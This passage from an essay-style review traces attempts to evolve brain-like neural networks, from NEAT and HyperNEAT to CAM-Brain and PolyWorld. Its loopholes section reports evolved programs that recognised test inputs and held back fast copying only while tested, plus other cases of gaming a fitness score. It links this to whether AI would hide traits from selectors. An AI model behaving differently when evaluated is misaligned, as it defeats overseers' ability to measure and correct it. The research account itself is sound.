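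Everything in the table came from trained models or from programs that people wrote, whereas an evolutionary search would start with random networks. These would almost certainly all score 0 on ARC-AGI-3, since even the best language models scored below 1 per cent when it appeared. Selection needs differences between candidates, and the test wouldn't show any until evolution had already made most of the necessary progress.

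### Loopholes

A fitness function can also fail because of a mistake its author never noticed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects many stories about this from researchers who run evolutionary experiments.

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks to move their joints. He wanted them to walk, so he scored their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Many evolved tall, rigid bodies and gained speed by falling over. Some also somersaulted to get further. Sims dealt with this by giving each creature time to collapse before he began measuring.

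Another case came from a university class in which students' programs played tic-tac-toe against each other on an unlimited board, with five in a row to win. One evolved player did extremely well by placing its marks very far from all the others. Its opponents tried to enlarge their stored copy of the board to include the distant mark, ran out of memory, crashed and lost the game. The evolved player won more games this way, although it had not become better at tic-tac-toe.

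In a third story, Charles Ofria wanted to keep self-copying, mutating computer programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The copying rate went up anyway. Ofria found that the test environment used different inputs from the main one, and that programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test inputs, so they passed the tests and still reproduced quickly in the main environment.

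Ofria's programs had no motives, yet they hid their traits from the test used to select them, because a few of their instructions happened to distinguish the test from their normal environment. This bears on the dispute about selfish AI, in which Boudry and Friederich thought that only a selfish AI would hide its traits from the people selecting it.

Experimenters usually fix a loophole once they notice it, and they could notice these because people know what walking or winning at tic-tac-toe looks like. A loophole in a test of intelligence might be much harder to notice, because a network exploiting it would earn high marks by doing something unfamiliar, and so would a network that was actually intelligent.

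### Objectives that lead away from the goal

Even if a score has no loopholes and only an intelligent network could get full marks, it could still be a useless guide, because selection compares the networks that exist now, and a higher score now need not mean that a network's descendants will get closer to the goal. An objective is called deceptive when the score rises along paths that never reach the goal.

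*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) describes an experiment in which a small evolving network steers a simulated robot through a maze. The robot can sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal. The usual fitness function rewards a robot for ending its run close to the goal. In the harder of the two mazes, heading for the goal leads into a dead end, where only a wall separates the robot from the goal. The route that reaches the goal is a long detour, and for much of it the robot is further from the goal than a robot stuck in the dead end. A network that takes only the first steps along this route therefore scores lower, and the program drops it.

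They compared this with novelty search, which ignores the goal and rewards robots for ending up where few robots have ended up before. The program keeps an archive of earlier final positions. *NOVELEAT*, a student paper on combining the two kinds of search, gives the formula for the novelty of a candidate x as its average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), for i = 1 to k

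Here μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour and dist measures how much two behaviours differ. In the maze, dist is the distance between two final positions. If k is 2 and the two nearest known positions are 3 and 5 units away, the novelty is 4. In a dead end where hundreds of robots have already stopped, the novelty is close to 0, so selection favours robots that stop elsewhere.

Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times. In the hard maze, novelty search found a route to the goal in 39 runs and the fitness function in 3. Rewarding progress was therefore no better than choosing parents at random, which succeeded in 4. In the easier maze, novelty search and the fitness function both usually worked, but the fitness function took about three times as many trials. Novelty search was also better at teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk.

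The maze was built to be deceptive, but intelligence may be a deceptive objective too. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that deception gets worse as goals become more ambitious, because the early steps towards a distant goal look less like the goal itself. Natural history fits this argument, since the ancestors of humans evolved nerve cells, eyes and hands long before they showed any sign of reasoning. A breeder who gave worms an intelligence test would have had no reason to keep the ones whose descendants would become intelligent.

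Cognizant's researchers met a small version of this problem with ARC puzzles. They originally planned to train a fitness function to guide an evolutionary search towards a puzzle's correct grid, but abandoned the plan because it worked less well than they had hoped. They don't explain why it fell short, but one plausible reason is that a grid with nearly every square right can come from entirely the wrong rule.

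#### Picbreeder and its stepping stones

Stanley's doubts about objectives grew out of Picbreeder, a website he and his students opened in 2007. It showed visitors a set of pictures, each drawn by a small evolving network. Visitors clicked on one they liked, and the site replaced the set with mutated copies of it. They could also publish a picture for others to evolve further. According to Quanta Magazine, Stanley found a picture that resembled an alien's face and began to breed it. By chance the eyes moved down and started to look like wheels, so he kept breeding it until he had a sports car. He thought he might never have got a car if he had set out to breed one.

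The alien's face was a stepping stone, meaning it led to a result it didn't resemble. Stanley and Brian Woolley later tested the idea by using pictures that visitors had bred as objectives for an automatic search, with fitness measuring how closely a candidate matched the chosen picture. The search failed to reproduce the more complicated pictures, even with many more generations than the visitors had needed. The same kind of network could draw these pictures, so the failure came from the objective. Stanley and Lehman later extended the argument to science and society in a book. FoAM's *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a set of reading notes on the book, quotes their complaint that people rarely question the value of framing every pursuit as an objective.

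The evidence from Picbreeder is useful, but it has a selection effect. People remember the car because it turned out well, but nobody using Picbreeder had to produce one. The car therefore doesn't show that an unplanned search can find a specific thing someone needs, such as general intelligence, rather than some other interesting result.

Picbreeder also supports the idea that judges can choose well without a definition. Visitors recognized interesting pictures, even ones that were halfway to becoming something else. But they could take in a whole picture at a glance, whereas someone judging whether a network is interesting has to run it in an environment and know what to look for.

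### Four ways to repair the criterion

Novelty search is the most radical of the proposed repairs because it drops the objective. But the experimenter still decides which differences between behaviours count. In the maze, final position was a good choice because robots can stop in only a limited range of places, one of which is the goal. If novelty had meant new patterns of wheel movement, robots could have kept producing novel behaviour by spinning on the spot. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall of the hard maze, so that robots could wander into empty space, novelty search rarely succeeded and did not clearly beat the fitness function.

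The space of possible behaviours is very large, and almost all of it is uninteresting. An experimenter would need a measure of behavioural change that ranks learning to count above learning to twitch differently. Writing that measure requires much of the knowledge about intelligence that the experimenter was trying to do without.

Staged tasks, the gradually harder tests that Shulman and Bostrom suggested, keep the objective but break it into steps, so that candidates always differ in ways selection can act on. Researchers who evolve robots often use them. They work when the experimenter knows the steps, but useful steps may look irrelevant to the goal. In Picbreeder, a picture of a car evolved from a picture of an alien's face, which nobody planning the steps to a car would have chosen as a starting point.

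In coevolution, candidates compete with each other, which raises the standard in the way that Channon described. This suits games such as Go, where the opponent is most of the environment. One well-known failure is a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so each generation can defeat the one before without improvements accumulating. Another occurs when one side gets so far ahead that every match has the same result, which again leaves selection with no differences to use. Competition also doesn't stop candidates from exploiting loopholes, as the tic-tac-toe player showed.

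POET, the obstacle-course generator from Clune's group, combines parts of all these ideas. Because it moves robots between courses, a robot can learn a useful skill on a course that nobody would have thought to prescribe. In one run, a robot on flat ground learned to shuffle on one knee. More training there would not have corrected this, because the gait already worked. POET moved a copy of the robot to a course with tree stumps, where it had to stand up to get over them. When POET moved the copy's descendant back to the flat course, it walked upright and faster than the original.

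The group also tested whether the detours were necessary. They trained new robots directly on difficult courses that POET had created and solved, using the same learning method, and the robots got stuck. The group then gave new robots a staged series of courses, leading by small steps from flat ground straight to the difficult course. This worked on some of the less severe courses but on none of the hardest. These results are the best evidence that generating tasks can produce solutions that a planned sequence does not, although they all concern walking over rough ground.

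POET selects courses by difficulty, which shows whether the robots can learn something from a course but not whether it is worth learning. With a richer generator, most of the learnable tasks would be pointless variations, such as walking over stumps of a slightly different height. To address this, Jenny Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune proposed OMNI in 2023, in which a language model selects the tasks that people would find interesting. Nobody could put this judgement into a formula, but the model learned it through gradient training on text that people had written.

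## Experiments that evolve brain-like networks for set tasks

Most experimenters avoid the problem of defining intelligence by choosing a task with an obvious score, such as keeping a pole upright. They then add features of real nervous systems to the networks they evolve, usually one at a time. A success shows that a network with the feature can evolve for that task, but not that general intelligence would follow, because the score rewards only what the task needs.

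### Wiring

When evolution sets only a network's weights, the designer has to guess how many hidden neurons the task needs. *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002) described a method called NEAT that evolves both the weights and the wiring.

Crossover is difficult when wiring varies. Suppose one network has hidden neurons A, B and C, and another has the same neurons in the order C, B, A. The networks behave identically, but their child could inherit C, B and C and lose A's function. Ten hidden neurons can appear in 3.6 million different orders, and the problem is worse if the parents also differ in size.

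NEAT solves this by giving each new connection a number that descendants inherit. In an invented example, every network starts with two inputs, neurons 1 and 2, connected directly to an output, neuron 3. A mutation then inserts a hidden neuron, 4, into the connection from 1 to 3. NEAT disables the old connection and adds two new ones. The connection into neuron 4 gets a weight of 1 and the connection out of it gets the old weight, so the network's behaviour changes little at first. Later, one descendant, P, gains a connection from 2 to 4. Another, Q, gains a connection from the output back to 4, which gives it a simple memory.

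| Gene number | Connection | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 → 3 | disabled | disabled |
| 2 | 2 → 3 | present | present |
| 3 | 1 → 4 | present | present |
| 4 | 4 → 3 | present | present |
| 5 | 2 → 4 | present | missing |
| 6 | 3 → 4 | missing | present |

A program that compared genomes by position would pair parent P's fifth gene with parent Q's, although they represent different connections. NEAT pairs genes 1 to 4 and takes each from either parent at random. It takes unmatched genes from the fitter parent. If the parents are equally fit, it takes unmatched genes at random, so a child could inherit both new connections.

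The same numbers let NEAT divide the population into species. New wiring usually lowers a network's score until its weights have had time to adjust, so in open competition it would disappear within a generation or two. NEAT therefore makes networks compete mainly with similar ones. It measures the distance between two genomes as

δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W

where E is the number of genes beyond the end of the other genome's numbering, D is the number of other unmatched genes, and W is the average difference between the weights of matching genes. N corrects for genome size and can be 1 for small genomes. In most of their experiments, Stanley and Miikkulainen set c₁ and c₂ to 1 and c₃ to 0.4, and put genomes in different species if δ exceeded 3. If the matching weights of P and Q differ by 0.5 on average, δ is 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2, so they belong to the same species. If another hidden neuron appears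 in Q, its two extra genes raise the distance to about 4.2, and Q's line becomes a new species.

The algorithm also divides each network's fitness by the number of networks in its species. If one species has 40 networks with an average score of 20, and a new species has 5 with an average of 15, the two receive offspring in the ratio 20 to 15. With the total population held at 45, the new species grows from 5 networks to about 19 despite its lower scores.

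NEAT starts with networks that have no hidden neurons, so evolution first searches over a few weights and keeps additional ones only when the extra connections prove useful.

Stanley and Miikkulainen first tried NEAT on XOR, a function that returns 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network needs at least one hidden neuron to compute it. With a population of 150 networks, NEAT found a solution in all 100 runs, taking an average of 32 generations, and the solutions averaged 2.35 hidden neurons.

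Their harder task was to balance two poles of different lengths on a moving cart. In one version, the network received the positions and speeds of the cart and poles. In the other, it received only the positions, so it needed recurrent connections to estimate the speeds. Earlier networks had solved the second version without estimating the speeds, by shaking the cart rapidly back and forth, so Frédéric Gruau's group had added a penalty for oscillation to the fitness function.

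When the networks did not receive the speeds, NEAT needed about 33,000 trials on average, compared with 169,000 for ESP, a method that evolves neurons for a fixed layout, and 840,000 for Gruau's own method. All three produced networks that handled new starting positions about equally well. To find out which parts of NEAT mattered, Stanley and Miikkulainen removed them one at a time and repeated the easier version of the task.

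| Version of NEAT | Average trials in successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3,600 | 0% |
| No crossover | 5,557 | 0% |
| Random wiring at the start | 23,033 | 5% |
| No species, random wiring at the start | 25,600 | 25% |
| Fixed wiring, 10 hidden neurons | 30,239 | 80% |

These results are good evidence that the parts of NEAT work together, but weaker evidence that evolved wiring is better in general. ESP did almost as well as NEAT on the easier task, and on the harder one it lost most of its time to restarts after getting stuck. Later comparisons of evolved and fixed wiring had contradictory results. The networks were also tiny, and NEAT's solutions to the easier task never had more than four hidden neurons.

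### Growth

NEAT's genome lists every connection, which is impossible for a large brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and, on a cautious estimate, 100 trillion connections. It takes about 36 bits to specify which neuron a connection leads to, so a full list would take up about 450 terabytes, roughly half a million times what the human genome holds.

A developmental encoding avoids the list by storing rules for growth. Scaruffi (2018), in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, traces the approach to Hiroaki Kitano, who in 1990 adapted the grammars that the biologist Aristid Lindenmayer had written to describe how organisms develop. Kitano's genome contains rules that replace one symbol with a square of four. Take an invented grammar with three rules:

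- S becomes A B in the top row and B A in the bottom row.
- A becomes 0 1 in the top row and 1 0 in the bottom row.
- B becomes 0 0 in the top row and 0 1 in the bottom row.

Starting from S, two rounds of replacement produce this table, where a 1 means that the row's neuron connects to the column's neuron.

| | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| From 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
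| From 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| From 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The result is two identical pairs of neurons, 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, joined by a link between 2 and 4. A single mutation to rule A would change both pairs. Each further round doubles the number of neurons, so ten rounds give 1,024 neurons and a table with about a million entries, from a set of rules that can still fit on a page.

Kitano evolved only the wiring and trained the weights with backpropagation. His networks had to pass a signal through a narrow hidden layer and reproduce it at the other end. He reported that evolution found good networks faster with the grammar than with a direct list of connections. But in 1998, Siddiqi and Lucas repeated the comparison and found that the direct list worked just as well.

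Gruau's cellular encoding works more like an embryo, starting with a single cell and a program of instructions. One instruction divides the cell into two that work side by side with the same inputs and outputs, another divides it into two that work in sequence, and others alter connections. A cell can also run part of the program again, so the same genes can build the same structure in several places. Gruau used this method to evolve pole-balancing networks, with a population of 16,384. These networks had at most two hidden neurons, and some had none, whereas people had been using ten.

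Stanley and Miikkulainen chose a direct encoding for NEAT partly because growth rules can bias a search in unforeseen ways. NEAT's 25-fold advantage over cellular encoding on pole balancing gives their choice only weak support. The task is a poor test of developmental encodings because a network with two hidden neurons has almost nothing for growth rules to compress.

Stanley later created his own developmental encoding, HyperNEAT, with David D'Ambrosio and Jason Gauci. The experimenter gives every neuron a position in space. NEAT then evolves a second, small network that takes the positions of two neurons and outputs the weight of the connection between them. The program runs this small network on every possible pair and leaves out connections whose weight is close to zero. If the output depends only on the distance between the two neurons, for example, every neuron connects to its neighbours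 in the same way. If it depends on distance from a midline, the two halves of the network mirror each other.

Because each neuron's position is a set of coordinates, the experimenter can add neurons between the existing ones without evolving the network again. In 2009 the three researchers evolved networks to locate the centre of the larger of two squares on a grid. The networks evolved on small grids, and some still worked when the researchers enlarged the grid to 55 by 55 points. At that size they had about 6,000 neurons and more than eight million connections.

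This is the best evidence that a short genome can specify a large working network. But the task suits the method unusually well, because finding a square requires the same operation at every point of the grid. Clune, Stanley and two colleagues found that HyperNEAT's advantage over genomes that list each connection separately shrank as problems became less regular. They got better results by running HyperNEAT first and then switching to a direct list, which could add exceptions to the overall pattern. In animals, learning from experience may provide such exceptions.

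### Dynamics

The networks so far update in steps, and most of their neurons respond only to their present input. Real neurons change continuously and at different speeds. A continuous-time recurrent network represents this with one equation for each neuron:

τᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(yⱼ + θⱼ) + Iᵢ

Here yᵢ is the state of neuron i, roughly its voltage, and Iᵢ is its input from sensors. The sum adds the outputs of other neurons, each multiplied by its connection weight wⱼᵢ. The function σ turns a neuron's state and its bias θⱼ into an output between 0 and 1. Without input, the term −yᵢ makes the state decay to zero. The time constant τᵢ sets how fast the state changes, so a neuron with a small τ follows its input closely, while one with a large τ responds to an average of its recent input. Neurons with different time constants can drive each other in cycles, so the network can produce a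 rhythm without a clock.

In *Evolving Dynamical Neural Networks for Adaptive Behavior* (1992), Randall Beer and John Gallagher used these networks to make a simulated six-legged insect walk. Each leg had five neurons, three of which controlled its muscles and foot. The six leg circuits were identical and connected to their neighbours in a symmetrical pattern, so a genome of 50 numbers described all 30 neurons. Fitness was the distance the insect covered.

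The insects evolved the tripod gait that real insects use when they walk fast, in which three legs support the body while the other three swing forward. Controllers that evolved with constant access to leg-angle sensors came to rely on them. Controllers that evolved without sensors generated the rhythm internally. When sensors were available only some of the time, the controllers evolved to walk with or without them, but used them to improve their gait when they could.

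Nobody specified this gait, which resembles one found in nature. But Beer and Gallagher supplied the most useful regularity themselves by using the same circuit for all six legs. A developmental encoding is supposed to let evolution discover this kind of repetition.

Pedersen and Risi (2023), in *Learning to Act through Evolution of Neural Diversity in Random Neural Networks*, tested how much a network could do if evolution changed only its neurons. Each connection kept the random weight it started with. Each neuron had an internal state and its own six evolved numbers, which determined how it combined that state with its input and what it passed on. Animal brains also contain many kinds of neuron, whereas nearly all artificial networks use one kind throughout a layer.

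Researchers evolved the neurons on three tasks: swinging up and balancing a pole, walking on two legs over bumpy ground, and driving a simulated car. The networks had 198, 220 and 844 neurons, and the largest had only a little over 5,000 evolved numbers. A genetic algorithm ran the first 100 generations, and an evolution strategy ran the rest. In all three tasks, these networks did about as well as networks with ordinary neurons and evolved weights. Two or three runs of each kind are too few to reveal small differences, but diverse neurons can clearly achieve much of what researchers normally achieve by adjusting the weights.

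### Spikes

The usual simplified model of a spiking neuron is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, whose voltage V follows

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I

where V_rest is the resting voltage, I the incoming current, R the resistance of the cell's membrane and τ its time constant. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron emits a spike and V returns to a lower value. In a version with discrete steps, suppose the voltage keeps 80 per cent of its value at each step, adds its input, and triggers a spike at 1. A steady input of 0.3 gives 0.30, 0.54, 0.73, 0.89 and 1.01, so the neuron fires on the fifth step. An input of 0.15 never raises the voltage above 0.75, so the neuron stays silent however long the input lasts.

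A spiking neuron either fires or doesn't, so a small change in a weight usually has no effect and occasionally has a sudden one, which leaves backpropagation with no slopes to follow. *Spiking Neural Network Architecture Search* (Svoboda and Adegbija, 2025) describes four main ways to train spiking networks. Researchers can substitute a smooth function for the spike when calculating slopes, train an ordinary network and convert it into a spiking one, let connections change according to the timing of spikes, or use evolution, which needs no slopes. Evolution can also choose the wiring, weights, thresholds and signal delays together. The best-known system of this kind, EONS, evolves small networks to fit the limits of neuromorphic chips, which are processors built from spiking units.

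In 2022, Catherine Schuman, who led the development of EONS, and her colleagues evolved spiking networks to control an autonomous race car. The networks were small and drove well, but took a long time to evolve. Svoboda and Adegbija say the method's main drawback is the amount of computation it requires, because it needs large populations and many generations, and simulating each spiking network takes many time steps. They also say that many automated searches for spiking designs adapt methods made for ordinary networks and overlook the timing of spikes. Much of this research therefore shows little about what spikes contribute that other signals could not.

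### Learning

In all these experiments except Kitano's, a network finished its life with the weights or neuron settings it started with. An evolved plasticity rule lets the connections change during life. In *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks* (2020), Elias Najarro and Sebastian Risi gave each connection a rule of the form

Δw = η(A·x·y + B·x + C·y + D)

where Δw is the change in weight, x is the activity of the sending neuron and y that of the receiving one. The genome held the five numbers η, A, B, C and D for every connection and no weights. Every life began with random weights, and the rules then changed them at each step using only x and y, without any reward or error signal.

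One set of networks learned to drive the simulated car that Pedersen and Risi later used. Another set started from random weights and took fewer than 100 time steps to learn to make a four-legged robot walk. Some of the robots had a damaged leg. The evolved rules could still make a robot walk with damage that had not occurred during evolution, whereas networks with fixed evolved weights did badly.

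The networks did adapt, but to a narrow range of conditions. They learned to walk or drive in each life because their ancestors had been selected for learning exactly that. The genome was also large. The car's network had about 91,000 connections, so evolution had to find more than 450,000 numbers, five times as many as if it had evolved the weights. In 2021, Pedersen and Risi reduced this number by letting many connections share a rule. They repeatedly merged similar rules during evolution, which cut the numbers for the walking robot from 61,440 to 1,920. The robots with fewer rules coped better with unfamiliar damage, perhaps because the genome no longer had room for rules that worked only in familiar cases.

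In *Evolving Interpretable Plasticity for Spiking Networks* (2021), Jakob Jordan and colleagues evolved rules for changing the connections in a network of spiking neurons. Each genome encoded a rule as a short mathematical formula that people can read, using only signals that a real connection might have access to. They scored the formulas by how well a neuron learned from rewards, from a target to imitate, and from a recurring pattern it had to pick out with no feedback. With rewards, evolution found efficient rules that nobody had described before. With targets, it rediscovered a form of gradient descent. Without feedback, it found several different formulas that worked equally well and resembled spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a connection strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one.

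The rediscovery of gradient descent gives both sides of the dispute some support, since it shows that evolution can find a good learning rule without being told how and that engineers already use a good one. However, the neurons and tasks were very simple, and a rule that works for one neuron may not work in a deep network.

In 2024 Erwan Plantec, Risi and colleagues combined learning with growth by evolving networks that add and remove connections throughout life in response to activity and reward. These networks could learn simple control tasks even when they started with no connections. Rewiring helped most when the rewards changed during a network's lifetime.

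In *NeuroTrain*, a survey of learning rules for spiking networks, Caviglia, Marostica and colleagues (2026) note that relaxing the restriction of connections to local signals often improves results on difficult tests. They also point out that learning in real brains depends on several processes working together, including changes in the neurons themselves and chemicals that regulate plasticity over wide areas. The evolved formulas for single connections capture only one of these processes.

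#### How learning guides evolution

Lifetime learning can help evolution even if nothing an individual learns enters its genome. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who described it in 1896. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan gave the standard demonstration in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987).

Hinton and Nowlan simulated creatures with 20 possible connections. Only one combination of present and absent connections was useful, and having 19 right gave no more advantage than having none. Without learning, evolution would have nothing to guide it towards that combination and would have to find one genome in 2²⁰, or about a million, by chance. Hinton and Nowlan therefore allowed a gene to leave its connection open. A creature could try up to 1,000 random settings of its open connections during its life, and the sooner it found the right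 combination, the more offspring it had.

At the start, about half of the genes were open, a quarter were right and a quarter were wrong. In a population of 1,000, about three creatures had no wrong genes, and the chance that at least one of them would find the combination by luck in the first generation was about two in five. Once one succeeded, its children inherited its right and open genes. Those with more right genes had fewer settings to try, so they succeeded sooner. Selection could therefore favour creatures that started closer to the single useful combination, and wrong genes nearly vanished within a few dozen generations.

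Many genes remained open to learning, because a creature that can quickly learn the last few settings gains little from inheriting them. Learning can therefore slow evolution as well as guide it. If every creature learns the task easily, they all score about the same, and selection no longer favours good genomes over mediocre ones. The effect also requires creatures to recognise success when they find it, an ability Hinton and Nowlan built in. It can partly remedy tests on which every early network scores zero, but only if a blind guess has a realistic chance of succeeding.

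### CAM-Brain, an attempt at scale

Hugo de Garis tried to combine network growth with spiking neurons at a scale nobody else had attempted. In 1993, at ATR, a research laboratory near Kyoto, he set out to build an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. According to the abstract of a Krasnow Institute talk, *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, he expected the project to finish on time.

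The brain was to consist of small evolved modules. As de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000), in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, explain, each module grew inside a cube of 13,824 cells:

1. The program places neurons in the cube and gives every cell a six-bit growth instruction, such as "turn left" or "split into three".
2. Each neuron sends out growth signals, which turn empty cells into branches that follow the instructions they meet.
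3. When growth stops, the program feeds spikes into the module and scores the spikes that come out.
4. A genetic algorithm evolves the growth instructions, typically with 30 to 100 modules for 200 to 600 generations.

Evolving one module took up to 69 minutes on the CAM-8, a computer that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had developed in 1989, so evolving 10,000 modules would have taken well over a year. Michael Korkin's company, Genobyte, therefore used 72 reconfigurable chips to build a machine that could evolve a module in about a second. According to the original specification, the machine could then run 32,768 modules of up to 1,152 neurons each, for a total of up to 37.7 million neurons, fast enough to control a robot kitten with 23 motors.

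De Garis and colleagues had tested the idea on single modules in software. One module computed XOR after about 20 generations, with a score of 240 out of 256. Another, with about 150 neurons, waited 30 time steps, fired for 20 and stopped, and took about 150 generations to evolve. The most ambitious module responded more strongly to a moving line than to random dots, and they compared it with cells in a cat's visual cortex. Those cells are remarkable because they respond selectively to a line's angle and direction of movement, but the team didn't test the module with other angles or directions. They concluded that evolution offers "superior engineering, but inferior science", as they had no idea how the module worked.

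Evolution was to supply only the modules. People had to decide what each module should do, write a fitness function for it and connect it to the others. De Garis and colleagues allowed half an hour of human work per module. The machine could evolve all 32,768 modules in about nine hours, at one second each, but specifying them would take more than 16,000 hours, or two years' work for four people. A billion neurons would have needed about 870,000 modules and more than 200 years of one person's work. That estimate leaves out the design of the brain as a whole, which the team expected to be the biggest challenge. The project therefore depended on direct design for work that advocates of evolution say people don't know enough to do.

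The delivered machines were larger than specified. *Genobyte's brain thinks for itself*, a press report, gives a figure of 74.5 million neurons and says Guinness World Records listed the machine in 2001 as the world's most complex artificial brain. Korkin showed the reporter a simulated walking cat on his laptop. The machine could run 74.5 million neurons, but an evolved brain of that size never controlled a robot.

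De Garis had moved in 2000 to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels that bought one of the machines for half a million dollars. *The exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis* (Broderick, 2002) reposts his account of what followed. The machine overheated and cut off the building's power until Starlab moved to new premises. Starlab never paid the full price, so Korkin, who could reach the machine over the internet, switched it off. By the time Starlab went bankrupt in mid-2001, de Garis had seen the machine run for about a month. ATR's project had closed on 28 February 2001, according to the encyclopaedia article *Hugo de Garis*.

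This is de Garis's side of a bitter quarrel, but the failure was at least partly financial, so it doesn't prove that brains made of evolved modules cannot work. The project also provided no evidence that they can, because it ended before anyone had joined thousands of modules together. De Garis and colleagues already knew that some modules would not evolve as intended.

### How large evolved networks have become

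The table compares the networks in this section with three animals. The fly figure comes from the FlyWire project's complete wiring map of an adult brain, published in 2024, and is somewhat higher than the rough figure of 100,000 in Shulman and Bostrom's estimate.

| Network or animal | Neurons | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Beer and Gallagher's insect | 30 | walks |
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | finds food, mates, learns to avoid harmful bacteria |
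| Najarro and Risi's driver | about 840 | steers a simulated car |
| CAM-Brain module | up to 1,152 | processes one kind of signal |
| HyperNEAT's visual network | about 6,000 | finds the larger of two squares |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | flies, navigates, courts, learns |
| CAM-Brain Machine, full capacity | about 75 million | no evolved brain of this size demonstrated |
| Human | about 86 billion | |

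Evolution has also been used on much larger networks that are less brain-like. In 2017 a group at Uber AI Labs evolved more than four million weights in a feedforward network that played video games. Since then, researchers have used evolution strategies to adjust language models with billions of weights, although gradient training had already given those models nearly all of their abilities.

Several evolved networks have more neurons than the worm, but none can do nearly as many different things. The worm's neurons are individually more complicated than artificial ones, and its nervous system evolved to handle a whole life rather than one task. The number of neurons is therefore a poor measure of progress. By 2000, hardware could hold tens of millions of simple neurons, so hardware capacity does not explain why evolved networks stayed small. NEAT could add any number of neurons, but the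 networks it evolved to balance two poles had four hidden neurons or fewer because the task did not require a larger network.

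## Simulated worlds with no stated goal

Once networks can balance two poles, a fitness function for pole balancing no longer favours more capable networks. Some researchers have therefore built simulated worlds where creatures eat, fight, reproduce and die, and no score determines which have offspring. Channon argued that competition between the creatures could then keep raising the standard for survival.

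### PolyWorld

*Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* (1994), by Larry Yaeger of Apple, describes a flat world with food, a few barriers and several hundred creatures. Yaeger wanted to explore artificial life as a path to AI, using what he thought were the key elements that had produced natural intelligence.

Each creature sees a strip of coloured pixels, which the program produces by drawing the world from the creature's position. It also senses its own energy and receives a random number. Seven output neurons make it eat, mate, fight, move forward, turn, change its field of view or light up a patch on its front. Every action, neuron and connection uses energy, so a large brain has to help the creature find enough extra food to replace the energy the brain uses. Two creatures reproduce if they overlap and both activate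 their mating neurons. A dead creature turns into food.

The genome does not list connections. It divides the neurons into groups and sets how densely each pair of groups connects, how orderly those connections are and how fast they learn. This takes 2,146 genes for a brain of up to 185 neurons, while an earlier version that listed every connection needed 40,000 for 200 neurons. The connections start at random strengths and change throughout life by a Hebbian rule:

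Δs = η(a₁ − 0.5)(a₂ − 0.5)

Here Δs is the change in a connection's strength, η its learning rate, and a₁ and a₂ the activities of the two neurons, which lie between 0 and 1. If η is 0.1 and both activities are 0.9, the connection gains 0.016. If one activity is 0.9 and the other 0.1, it loses the same amount. PolyWorld's networks thus had local learning, a compact genome and a penalty for brain tissue, a combination found in few networks evolved for set tasks.

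PolyWorld still used a fitness function to get populations started, because most random creatures cannot reproduce fast enough to replace those that die. The program bred from the creatures that scored best for eating, mating, moving and living a full life, and stopped once births kept up with deaths. Some populations sustained themselves from the beginning, though others never reached that point.

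Several simple ways of life evolved repeatedly.

| Yaeger's name | Behaviour | Why it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Frenetic joggers | Ran straight ahead, always ready to eat and mate | The world had no edges or barriers and enough food to run into |
| Indolent cannibals | Stayed near their relatives, mated with them, killed them and ate them | Mates were always close |
| Edge runners | Ran round the edge of the world | Other runners supplied mates and, when they died, food |
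| Dervishes | Turned rapidly | They avoided a deadly drop at the edge but still met food and mates |

Yaeger tested his explanation of the cannibals' behaviour by removing the food that dead creatures left behind. The behaviour still evolved, so its main benefit was a supply of mates.

None of these strategies requires eyesight. In other runs, creatures sped up when they saw something, fled or fought back when attacked, and slowed down on reaching food. In the latest run that Yaeger described, they also sought out food and circled it, and some followed each other in small swarms. He had not yet examined the networks that produced this behavior, and he judged the creatures no more intelligent than the lowest living organisms.

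### Selection or drift

More capable behaviour suggests that the creatures' brains were becoming more complex, but selection may not have been the cause. If the first brains are almost as simple as possible, random changes will tend to make later ones more complex even without selection. *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns, 2011) describes a way to distinguish between the two explanations.

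They measured complexity from the activity of a creature's neurons over its whole life:

C = H(X) − Σ H(xᵢ | all other neurons)

H(X), the entropy of the whole network, measures how unpredictable its activity is. Each term in the sum is the uncertainty left about one neuron when you know what all the others are doing. An invented network of three neurons, each on half the time, shows what kind of activity gets a high score.

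| How the neurons behave | H(X), bits | Sum, bits | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three are independent | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| All three always match | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two are independent, and the third is on when exactly one of them is | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Complexity is highest when neurons do different things but still depend on each other.

Yaeger and colleagues first ran PolyWorld normally, without the old fitness function, and recorded every birth and death. They then ran it again from the same starting point. Whenever a birth had occurred in the first run, the program picked two parents at random, and whenever a death had occurred, it killed a random creature. The second run therefore had the same number of births and deaths but no selection. They ran ten such pairs, with each run lasting 30,000 time steps, or about 400 generations.

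For roughly the first 4,000 steps, complexity rose faster with selection than without it. Complexity in the runs with selection then levelled off, and the runs without selection overtook them at around step 7,000. From about step 8,000 to the end, complexity was significantly higher without selection, reaching about 0.33 compared with 0.28.

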